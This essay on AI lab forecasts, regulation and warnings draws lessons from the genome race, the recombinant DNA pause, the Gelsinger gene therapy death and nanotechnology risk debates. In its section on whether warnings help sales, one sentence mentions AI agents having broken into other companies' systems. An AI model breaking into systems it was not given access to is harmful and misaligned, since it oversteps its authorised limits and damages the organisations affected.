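Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this charge against Amodei, who had just called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, believes Amodei means what he says. But he objects that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any proposal that got in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already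 does.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedding outside evaluators in labs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He would rather have regulators hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

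His criticism of the evaluators is persuasive, but it supports giving them legal backing, which would strengthen Amodei's idea. A rule can also benefit both the public and the company that proposes it. Economists call alliances between principled and self-interested supporters of a rule "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers and preachers who both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Voters could not tell from the sellers' motives whether the bans were wise.

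The AI Now Institute makes a different charge, that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm current systems cause. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that labs use AGI to obtain rules they like. Both could be true if debates about future systems displace laws about current ones, but then critics need to show that legislators would otherwise have passed those laws.

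### Do warnings help a lab sell?

Some warnings make the product more appealing. An executive who says that a model may soon outthink every scientist is also describing something customers would like to buy. But a bank choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts will not be reassured to hear that such agents have broken into other companies' systems. And if governments took the gravest warnings literally, they could forbid a lab to train its next model, so issuing those warnings for publicity would be a large risk.

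Anthropic's prospectus gives a rare look at what an AI lab tells potential investors. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The section on risks runs to 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Meta's at 15,600.

However, the length of the filing's risk discussion is a poor guide to its emphasis. Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to people other than investors.

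If warnings of catastrophe attracted capital, a company would emphasise them when selling shares. Anthropic seems to have toned them down in its prospectus and put recursive self-improvement at the centre of its plan. This suggests that investors are drawn to the promise of AGI rather than its danger. A prospectus is written partly to protect the company from lawsuits over undisclosed risks, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately believe. The warnings may still impress governments and potential recruits, which would bring authority if not money.

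### Were the forecasts inflated?

The critics' case would be much stronger if the labs' forecasts had proved wildly exaggerated. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress.

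The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb, which would have worked well, was to assume that anything they promised within six months would take between six and 18. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that about half a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI proof of one in September 2026.

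Todd was partly judging his own forecasts, although he reports that his two clear misses were both too cautious. Most of the forecasts also concern test scores and revenue, which are easier to measure than AGI. They can't confirm that AI will double the human lifespan, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had expected. Still, although critics usually accuse AI executives of exaggerating what their technology will soon do, the doubters were less accurate over those 18 months.

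### How a true promise can distort choices

An accurate forecast can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an engineer correctly predicts that a town will need a new bridge within two years, and the builders use her forecast to justify skipping the load tests. Later traffic would confirm the demand she predicted, but it wouldn't show that the bridge is safe. Similarly, if AGI arrives in 2028, that won't show that a lab was right to cut its testing in 2026.

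Barkett worries mainly about the options that nobody considers. In their essays, Altman and Amodei hardly mention the possibility that AI might develop more slowly or under different institutions. The 77% of researchers who preferred a different goal for the field were describing such an alternative. Correctly predicting when AGI arrives doesn't address their view, which was about what is worth building.

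Investors who believe in AGI also help the forecast come true by paying for computing power, though money can't make an impossible technology work. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought broad advances in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the program failed even by its own standards.

### Telling belief from strategy

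Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that predicted dates for AGI often move with funding cycles. In January 2025, for example, Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the company's $40 billion round followed in April. But labs raise money so often that almost any statement will fall close to a funding round. A fairer test would be to collect every dated forecast and check whether leaders gave earlier dates just before raising money than just after, accounting for new technical results.

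Comparing what the same person tells different audiences would also help. If an executive warned senators that AGI was two years away while signing internal plans that assumed ten, that would be strong evidence that the warning was strategic. No such documents have come to light at the leading labs. Their computing contracts are some evidence that they believe their forecasts, since committing $800 billion would be a huge gamble for a company that privately expected slow progress. But such a company might also do so to keep up with its rivals.

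Those contracts are evidence only that a lab expects powerful AI to arrive and be profitable, not that it takes the danger seriously. To show that, a lab would have to make a large sacrifice that makes sense only if the danger is real. Karpf thinks Amodei failed such a test, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei could reply that the money from going public keeps a careful company at the frontier. But a lab could defend almost any profitable decision this way, so the reply can't count as evidence that Anthropic is careful.

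## Genomics: what a race did to openness and caution

In the late 1990s a publicly funded project and a private company raced to read the human genome, the complete DNA sequence of a human being. Both expected the result to transform medicine. Because that race is over, historians and economists can say more about its effects than anyone can yet say about the race to AGI.

### A promise with a price and a date

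DNA stores genetic information in the order of four chemical units called bases, and the human genome has about three billion bases. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* recounts how quickly a plan to work out their order won US government support. Scientists developed the idea at meetings in 1985 and 1986, and by the start of fiscal year 1988, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) both had budgets for it.

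NIH and DOE's plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), said the sequence would help people "understand and eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 known genetic diseases, along with other illnesses that are partly inherited. It estimated the cost at about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years. The Scientist's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* put the total at some $3 billion and found that few people doubted the result would be worth it. NIH and DOE put the plan into effect on October 1, 1990, so the sequence was due around 2005, but the plan set no date for the treatments.

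In 1990 even experienced laboratories spent $2 to $5 on each base. At that price, the sequencing alone would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. To stay within the total they had promised, the agencies set a five-year target of 50 cents per base and refused to consider sequencing even one whole chromosome until the price fell to that level. Engineers had roughly met the target by October 1998.

### A fixed share for ethics

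NIH and DOE also set aside about 3% of the budget, or about $6 million a year at full funding, to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the share rose to 5% in 1992. The money paid for research grants, workshops, public meetings and teaching materials. Scholars were to study, for example, how to stop employers and insurers from discriminating against people over their genes, and what patients should do with a devastating diagnosis that came years before any treatment.

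Fixing the share at 3% of the genome budget made the amount easy to work out, because anyone could look up the budget. OpenAI, by contrast, never settled how to measure the 20% of computing power it promised its Superalignment team.

But the ethics studies had no power over the sequencing. Large-scale sequencing had to wait until the cost fell to 50 cents a base, but not for a law against genetic discrimination. The agencies asked the scholars for "policy options", which Congress could take up or ignore. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the ethics programme had no good way of turning its research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Other critics doubted that scholars funded by the project would ask whether it should go ahead at all.

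The programme may still have helped change the law. In the mid-1990s, advisers it supported called for limits on health insurers' use of genetic information. In 2008, five years after the project ended, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.

### The Bermuda rules

Geneticists traditionally kept their data until they published a paper. In 1992 NIH and DOE shortened the wait by giving the researchers they funded six months to release their maps and sequences. In February 1996, about 50 people from the Human Genome Project's laboratories and funders met in Bermuda at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of a worm's genome, proposed that the large centres release human sequence automatically, preferably every day, as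 soon as they had assembled a stretch longer than 1,000 bases. Finished sequence would go straight into public databases.

Daily release let laboratories see what others were doing, avoid duplicating it and catch mistakes. It also made patents harder to get, because an inventor generally can't patent what is already public. This mattered because in 1991 NIH itself had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments, many from genes whose function nobody knew. It later abandoned the applications, but companies were filing similar ones.

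Some leading scientists objected. Maynard Olson, who favoured open access and had no wish to patent sequences, boycotted the meeting because he thought researchers needed more than a day to check that their machines were working properly. Craig Venter, whose team had sequenced the fragments that NIH tried to patent, opposed requiring every laboratory to release data daily.

Maxson Jones and colleagues show that some centres did not fully follow the rule and in 1997 were still releasing data only once a quarter. The main pressure to comply came from funders. Germany's research ministry had planned to give a group of companies three months of privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who ran the genome programme at NIH, and his counterpart at DOE warned the ministry that this would put Germany outside the project. By the next year's meeting, the ministry had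 dropped the plan for human sequencing.

To discourage empty promises, the project also limited how much of the genome a centre could reserve to sequence. From 1997, a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before.

Hilgartner's *Reordering Life* (2017) uses the term "knowledge control regimes" for arrangements like these, which settle who controls knowledge, when they must share it and what others may do with it. Daily release settled when to share data but created a problem over credit, since outsiders could now analyse a laboratory's data and publish first. The project's leaders spent years revising the rules to deal with this. Openness needed rules and enforcement, just as secrecy did. The project had adopted openness two years before its best-known rival existed.

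### Celera enters the race

In May 1998 Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a new firm, soon named Celera, to sequence the whole genome faster and more cheaply. The public project mapped large pieces of DNA before sequencing each one. Celera would skip the mapping, break the entire genome into small fragments and use computers to reassemble them. Celera planned to sell access to its database and patent a limited number of valuable genes.

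*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) reports that Celera aimed to finish within three years. That meant 2001, four years before the public project's target date. Some members of Congress wondered why taxpayers should pay for the same thing twice. At a House hearing in June, Collins argued that Celera's plan to release data every three months was weaker than the public project's daily release, and that the company could abandon the plan. Celera never did release data quarterly. The daily-release rule, which had divided geneticists two years earlier, had become one of the main arguments for keeping the public project alive. Waterston later doubted that the rule would have had such an impact without Celera.

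That October the public project promised the full sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than planned, although laboratories had finished only about 6% of it (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*). It also promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001, covering at least 90% of the genome with at least 99% accuracy.

Celera may not deserve all the credit for the public project's faster schedule. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (Goodman, 1998) reports that Collins admitted the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the public laboratories could already go faster and would do so even if Celera gave up. Many people in the private sector didn't believe him, but his claim had some support, because Sulston and Waterston had thought before Celera existed that the project could finish before 2005. The draft sequence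 is better evidence of Celera's influence, because the original plan had not included one. The project's advisers feared that a draft would waste money or that people would accept it as the final version.

In 1999 the public project concentrated its sequencing in five large centres and adopted the same new machines as Celera. On June 26, 2000, Venter and Collins joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that both projects had completed a first survey of the genome. A DOE official had negotiated the joint announcement. Neither side had a finished sequence, and they published their drafts only in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and declared its work complete in April 2003, though it left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't handle. Another group of scientists filled those in by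 2022.

Competition changed the order of the work more than its final quality. The public project produced a rough version first, but it kept its original standard for finished sequence, no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The ethics programme kept its funding, but it had two years less to prepare society for the finished sequence, and nobody sped up the laws to match. Similarly, an AI lab that runs all its promised tests while building faster leaves its safety researchers less time to prepare.

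### What Celera's property rights cost

Celera did more lasting damage by restricting access to its data. From 2001 anyone could view the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But users couldn't pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

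Williams, an economist, used this temporary control as a natural experiment. She identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of those then known, that Celera had sequenced first. She compared them with 2,851 genes that also became available in 2001 but were never under Celera's control, and checked what researchers had done with each group by 2009:

| | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of scientific publications, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
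| Share with at least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Share with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The raw gap exaggerates the effect, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first. To correct for this, Williams accounted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. She also followed the same genes over time and found that publications on them rose once the genes became public. She estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

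In her most striking comparison, she looked only at Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict its release year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but knowledge about the later group stayed behind. Her results are consistent with a gene permanently losing a full year of research for each extra year under Celera's control.

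The race may still have been worthwhile. If the first group lost one year and the second group two, the longest delays Celera's terms could have caused on this reading, the total loss was 2,317 gene-years. Delaying all 27,882 genes in Williams's data by one month would have caused about the same loss. So if Celera's entry brought the whole sequence forward by much more than a month, medical research probably gained on balance. This calculation treats all genes as equally valuable, which they aren't, and the speed-up itself is disputed. Williams does not try to settle whether the race was worthwhile. She suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to make its data public, which would have kept the speed and avoided the loss.

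### The pause on recombinant DNA

A generation earlier, biologists had halted experiments with a powerful new technique, recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which has relatives that live in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

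In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Several of the signers did such work themselves. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards. Laboratories would take stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, rely partly on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and continue to avoid the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

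Nobody had been hurt, and the feared organisms did not exist, so this is a clear case of an expectation producing caution. The request was also easy to accept because it covered only a few experiments and lasted about seven months, until a meeting that the letter had proposed. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that this had let them speak freely, and that speaking freely would be harder now that so many biologists worked for companies.

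Commercial interest was already growing during the pause, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. By 1977 several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin, which promised fame and a valuable drug. That year *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Nobody was harmed, and the rule turned out to be stricter than necessary. NIH began relaxing its guidelines the following year. Still, a team in a close race had broken a binding rule less than three years after scientists kept to a voluntary pause when there was little to win.

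### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients working copies of faulty genes, was one of the great medical hopes of the 1990s. The first approved trial began in 1990. In 1995, a panel advising NIH found no clear proof that any gene therapy had worked in patients, and it blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling the results.

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. His case was fairly mild, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. He volunteered for a gene therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, knowing it was unlikely to help him. The researchers had first considered testing the treatment on babies with the fatal form, but a university ethicist advised that desperate parents couldn't give free consent. On September 13, 1999, doctors injected Gelsinger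 with a weakened cold virus carrying the missing gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had treated him although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The team had also failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier patients, which should have halted the trial. Monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar treatment, but the consent form didn't mention this. When NIH asked about other trials using the same kind of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

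James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. He and the university held shares in the company. The university appointed an outside panel, which urged it to review its conflict-of-interest rules. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

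The inquiries established that the team had broken rules and that people involved had a financial interest in success. They did not prove that this financial interest caused the breaches, and Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial. The researchers may have pressed on partly because they believed they were close to saving children's lives. That motive is harder to regulate than greed, and it is common in AI labs, whose leaders also expect their work to cure diseases.

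Unlike the biologists of 1974, the gene therapists worked under detailed rules and had already seen warning signs, but no one outside the team saw those signs in time. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped all of the institute's human trials.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The genome race had a fixed finish line, whereas AI companies don't agree on what AGI is. Everyone agreed roughly how many bases the genome had, and anyone could count how many a laboratory had released. Coming second also mattered little, because the public project could still finish the sequence and give it away, and owning a copy for two years gave Celera no power to stop it. A lab that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage has a much stronger reason to hurry.

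Openness was also safer in genomics than it is in AI. A published gene sequence could help drug companies and embarrass a careless laboratory, but few people could have done much harm with it. Publishing a powerful AI model might put it in the hands of criminals, so an AI lab has a reason for secrecy that Celera never had. That reason doesn't cover everything a lab might want to hide. Gene therapists failed to report side effects, which resemble a lab's safety incidents more closely than anything in the genome project resembles a dangerous model. Publishing those side effects would have protected patients.

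The biggest difference between the genome race and AI development is who paid for the work. NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded about 90% of the public project's human sequencing, so they could insist on daily release and threaten to exclude those who refused. They could also fund two more years of work after the race ended in a tie. The leading AI labs are all private companies competing with one another, and no single funder can set terms for them. If one of them releases a rough version first, no public rival is committed to finishing the job properly.

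Scientists could also correct mistakes in the genome sequence later. They spent years filling gaps in the 2000 draft, and the errors did little harm in the meantime. Gelsinger's doctors had no chance to correct their mistakes, and a lab that rushed out a dangerous AI system might not have one either.

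## Nanotechnology: which dangers a promise brings into view

In January 2000, President Clinton announced a large increase in federal spending on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel and a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress. Other people had already imagined tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing. Scientists and governments had to decide which of the field's dangers to study before they knew which ones were real, and AI labs now face the same problem.

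### One word for two programmes

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", machines no bigger than a protein that would build almost any object from individual molecules. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists later used the word "nanotechnology" for much more ordinary work. They made particles, coatings and electronic parts between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size, because materials often behave differently at that scale.

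*The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) blames scientists for much of the confusion because they gave one name to two fields, one that might improve today's world and another that might remake or destroy it. According to *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004), people would have thought of making new materials at this scale as synthetic chemistry or materials science some fifteen years earlier. By 2004, researchers in almost all the natural and engineering sciences were doing nanotechnology. The physicist Richard Jones argues that nanotechnology was less a new scientific field than a social and political project.

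The shared name helped to raise money for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which drew some of its appeal from machines it had no plans to build. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes the campaign for the initiative. Its main organiser, Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted to strip the field of its exaggerated claims and win support for realistic research. His first report, in 1997, was sober, but Drexler's visions reappeared as the campaign intensified. In 1998 Neal Lane, soon to become Clinton's science adviser, told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

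### The money and the trillion-dollar forecast

The federal government spent $115 million on nanotechnology in 1997. For 2001, the initiative's first year, Congress approved $465 million, 72% more than the year before. By 2004 annual funding was almost a billion dollars, and in December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising another $3.7 billion over four years.

Clinton's outside science advisers had warned that whichever country led in nanotechnology would have great economic and military advantages for decades. Japan and Europe already had programmes. Clinton said the government had to pay because some of the goals would take 20 years or more. Public funding gave the field a protected space, since no company would have waited that long for a profit.

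Science managers predicted a world market of $1 trillion for nanotechnology products by 2015, with some two million workers making them. Whether they were right depends on what one counts. The consultancy Lux Research estimated that sales of products containing nanotechnology passed $1 trillion in 2013. But a count of this kind includes the whole price of the finished product, so a $30,000 car with $30 worth of special coating adds $30,000 to the total. BCC Research, using a much narrower definition, put the 2014 market at about $26 billion. Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns in-the-Making* cites a 2008 Lux projection of more than $4 trillion by 2015, which sales missed even on the broader count.

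AI revenue forecasts are easier to check because customers pay the labs directly. But anyone who forecasts the value of "AI-enabled" products can use the same trick.

### Grey goo

The promise and the catastrophe Drexler described both came from the assembler's ability to build almost anything, including a copy of itself. Self-copying would make goods very cheap, since a factory could grow from a single machine, but it would also make an escaped machine very hard to stop.

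In *Engines of Creation* Drexler worked through an example. Suppose a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy of itself, and every copy does the same. After ten hours there have been 36 doublings, so there are

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

replicators. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of materials or energy first, which of course they would. The disaster became known as "grey goo". Selin (2006) notes that futuristic promises and threats had saturated nanotechnology ever since the field began to take shape.

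In April 2000, while Congress was considering the initiative's first budget, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that self-replicating machines could threaten humanity and urged researchers to stop. But McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced the debate in Congress, which approved the money that autumn. Support from the semiconductor industry seems to have mattered more.

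### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 1999 he had told Congress that nanotechnology was about to open "a golden new era". In a 2001 article for *Scientific American* he argued that assemblers could never work, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published his exchange of letters with Drexler.

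Smalley had two main objections. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would need several "fingers" to guide all the atoms around the reaction site. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that some atoms would bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry. The ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they follow instructions to build proteins. Smalley answered that if Drexler meant enzymes and ribosomes, these work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things, not steel or computer chips. Drexler said he meant mechanical systems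 that would work without water. Smalley thought this ignored how complicated chemical reactions are.

Smalley then wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children," and promised that there would be no such monster as the self-replicating robot. Bush signed the $3.7 billion law two days after the exchange appeared.

Neither man proved his case. Smalley had shown that one way of building an assembler would fail, but Drexler had no working design. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems might achieve. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built an assembler. Drexler came to think that grey goo was the wrong thing to worry about. In a 2004 article, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines capable of replicating uncontrollably, so somebody would have to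 build a dangerous replicator on purpose.

### Why the field's leaders dismissed the danger

Drexler believed that the initiative's leaders had abandoned molecular machines because "public concern regarding its dangers might interfere with research funding". The initiative had left out his own work, but his accusation has some support. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, the chairman of the subcommittee that controlled the National Science Foundation's budget mentioned the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food. McCray writes that nanotechnology's advocates could easily imagine a similar reaction to their own field.

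Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, argues that claims about the future help decide what counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it. On that account, declaring assemblers impossible calmed the public and also excluded Drexler, along with the catastrophe he warned of, from the field.

A more innocent explanation is that most chemists thought Drexler was wrong. Critics were calling his ideas a "nanoreligion" as early as 1991, years before there was an initiative to protect, and Smalley gave chemical reasons that other scientists could examine. Scientists could sincerely reject the danger and also want to protect their funding, and those who thought it imaginary would be especially annoyed if it threatened their grants. But the leaders were less strict about Drexler's promises than about his dangers, which is harder to explain by chemistry alone. Sparrow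 (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, noted that enthusiasts often described nanotechnology both as a force that would change the world and as more of the same.

The leaders may have misjudged the public too. Arie Rip, van Lente's colleague, examined their beliefs in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He uses "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that people use to decide what to do next without having checked it systematically. One such theory was that public opinion about any new technology goes from "wow" to "yuck", as it supposedly had with genetically modified organisms. Rip thought this got the history wrong. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA doesn't fit the theory either, because the biologists doing the experiments were the first to raise the alarm.

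*Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, Jones's summary of Rip's article, describes how many insiders feared a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of escaped nanorobots. They thought it would turn people against the whole field. Surveys found much less fear than the insiders expected, and a poll that McCray cites suggested that many people had hardly heard of nanotechnology. Rip diagnosed the insiders with "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear.

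This is a shared expectation about the public rather than the technology, and it can distort decisions about safety. Someone who thinks the main danger is a frightened public will try to reassure people, which is quicker and cheaper than testing particles on animals.

### The danger already on sale

By 2003 some scientists were worried about the nanoparticles that companies were already making. A material that is harmless in a lump may behave differently as a fine dust, because much more of its surface is exposed and the particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) called public concern about nanoparticles reasonable, but reported that scientists considered grey goo ridiculous.

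That summer the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In their report, published in July 2004, the two academies found no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible, or that mainstream scientists or companies were trying to build them. They concluded that most nanotechnology posed no new risks, but they were concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes that people might breathe in, swallow or absorb. They recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals even when the same substance was already sold in larger pieces, and that factories and laboratories assume they were hazardous until somebody showed otherwise.

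The report also called for a research centre on the effects of nanoparticles, costing £5 million to £6 million a year. The government didn't fund one. In 2007 its scientific advisers found that it had been spending about £600,000 a year on such research.

The United States spent more, but still only a small part of the total. In 2006 federal agencies reported about $38 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks, just under 3% of the initiative's budget. The share reached almost 5% in 2010 and about 7% by the middle of the decade, partly because the total budget had shrunk. But when Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined the 119 projects behind the 2006 figure, they found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were not mainly about risk. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counted only $13 million of highly relevant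 work, or about 1% of the budget. By February 2008 the center's inventory listed 606 consumer products that were said to contain nanotechnology.

### The nanotube experiment

Carbon nanotubes are hollow threads of carbon, very strong for their weight, and companies were already producing thousands of tonnes of them a year. They also look like asbestos, whose long, thin fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs that often appears decades after exposure. Immune cells normally swallow foreign particles, but they can't swallow a fibre longer than themselves, so it stays in place and causes inflammation.

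In May 2008 a team led by Ken Donaldson at the University of Edinburgh published a pilot study, *Carbon Nanotubes Introduced into the Abdominal Cavity of Mice Show Asbestos-Like Pathogenicity*, that tested whether nanotubes cause the same kind of harm as asbestos. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, the researchers injected the abdomens of mice with one of four samples of nanotubes, two long and two short, or with long or short asbestos fibres. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles the one around the lungs. Later they washed out the cavity, examined the fluid and checked the lining for damage.

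Long fibres of either material caused strong inflammation and granulomas, small scar-like clumps of immune cells. The comparison between long and short nanotubes makes the result convincing, because the short ones should have done similar harm if carbon nanotubes were poisonous as a substance. The team noted that businesses were investing heavily on the assumption that nanotubes were no more hazardous than graphite, and urged "great caution" before selling products containing them.

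The experiment didn't show that nanotubes cause cancer, since no mouse developed a tumour. It also didn't show that people would inhale enough long fibres for them to reach the lining of the lungs. *A Nano-Mesothelioma False Alarm* (2010), a critique on a legal website, correctly objected that injecting fibres into a mouse's abdomen doesn't imitate a person breathing them in, but Donaldson's team had presented the work as a pilot study. Donaldson told Chemistry World, in *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*, that researchers needed to know more about workplace exposure.

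Later research supported some of the concern. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it had too little evidence to decide about most other nanotubes. In 2016 a Japanese team reported lung cancers, though no mesothelioma, in rats that had inhaled the same type for two years. The earlier experiment was also useful to manufacturers, because a company that knows length is the problem can make shorter tubes.

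### Waiting games

Information from companies was missing, as was money for research. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes the response when the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer information about their materials. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had responded, with information on 123 materials. About 90% of the different nanomaterials probably on the market went unreported, and many submissions lacked data on hazards or exposure. Only four companies agreed to help with new tests. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in more than two years.

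EPA wanted data to write sensible rules. The companies had little reason to pay for tests before any rules specified which tests would count, especially as a bad result might frighten their customers. American law made this worse by generally requiring some evidence that an existing chemical might be dangerous before EPA could order a company to test it. EPA nonetheless called the programme a success, and did not introduce compulsory reporting until 2017.

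This resembles what Rip and two colleagues call a waiting game. They studied it mainly among companies in two areas of nanotechnology: electronics printed on flexible plastic, and tiny carriers that deliver drugs inside the body. Broad promises attracted government money in both areas but left companies with no idea which product to make. In printed electronics, for example, oxygen and moisture ruin the materials, so every product needs a protective layer. Few firms worked on one, because it would pay only if the industry grew, and the industry could hardly grow without it.

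Suppose that developing the layer costs a firm $10 million and will earn it $20 million if other companies build the rest of the product. The firm puts the chance of that at 40%. If it invests now, it can expect to lose $2 million:

$$0.4 \times 20 - 10 = -2$$

If it waits until it can see what the others have done, it will spend the $10 million only if there is a market. Arriving late might cut its earnings to $18 million, so waiting is worth

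$$0.4 \times (18 - 10) = 3.2$$

or $3.2 million. It waits. The other companies make the same calculation, and the product never appears, even though all of them believe in printed electronics.

The supplier of chipmaking machines in the earlier example prepared despite worse odds, because being late would have cost it $100 million in orders. The firm here would lose only $2 million by being late. So when people all accept a promise, whether they race or wait depends a great deal on how much they would lose by coming second.

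In a waiting game, fewer new products reach the market, but nobody has chosen to slow down for the sake of safety. No one uses the extra time to run tests, and existing products stay on sale. From outside, the delay can still look like caution, and campaigners who wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles until someone had shown the particles were safe might even have welcomed it.

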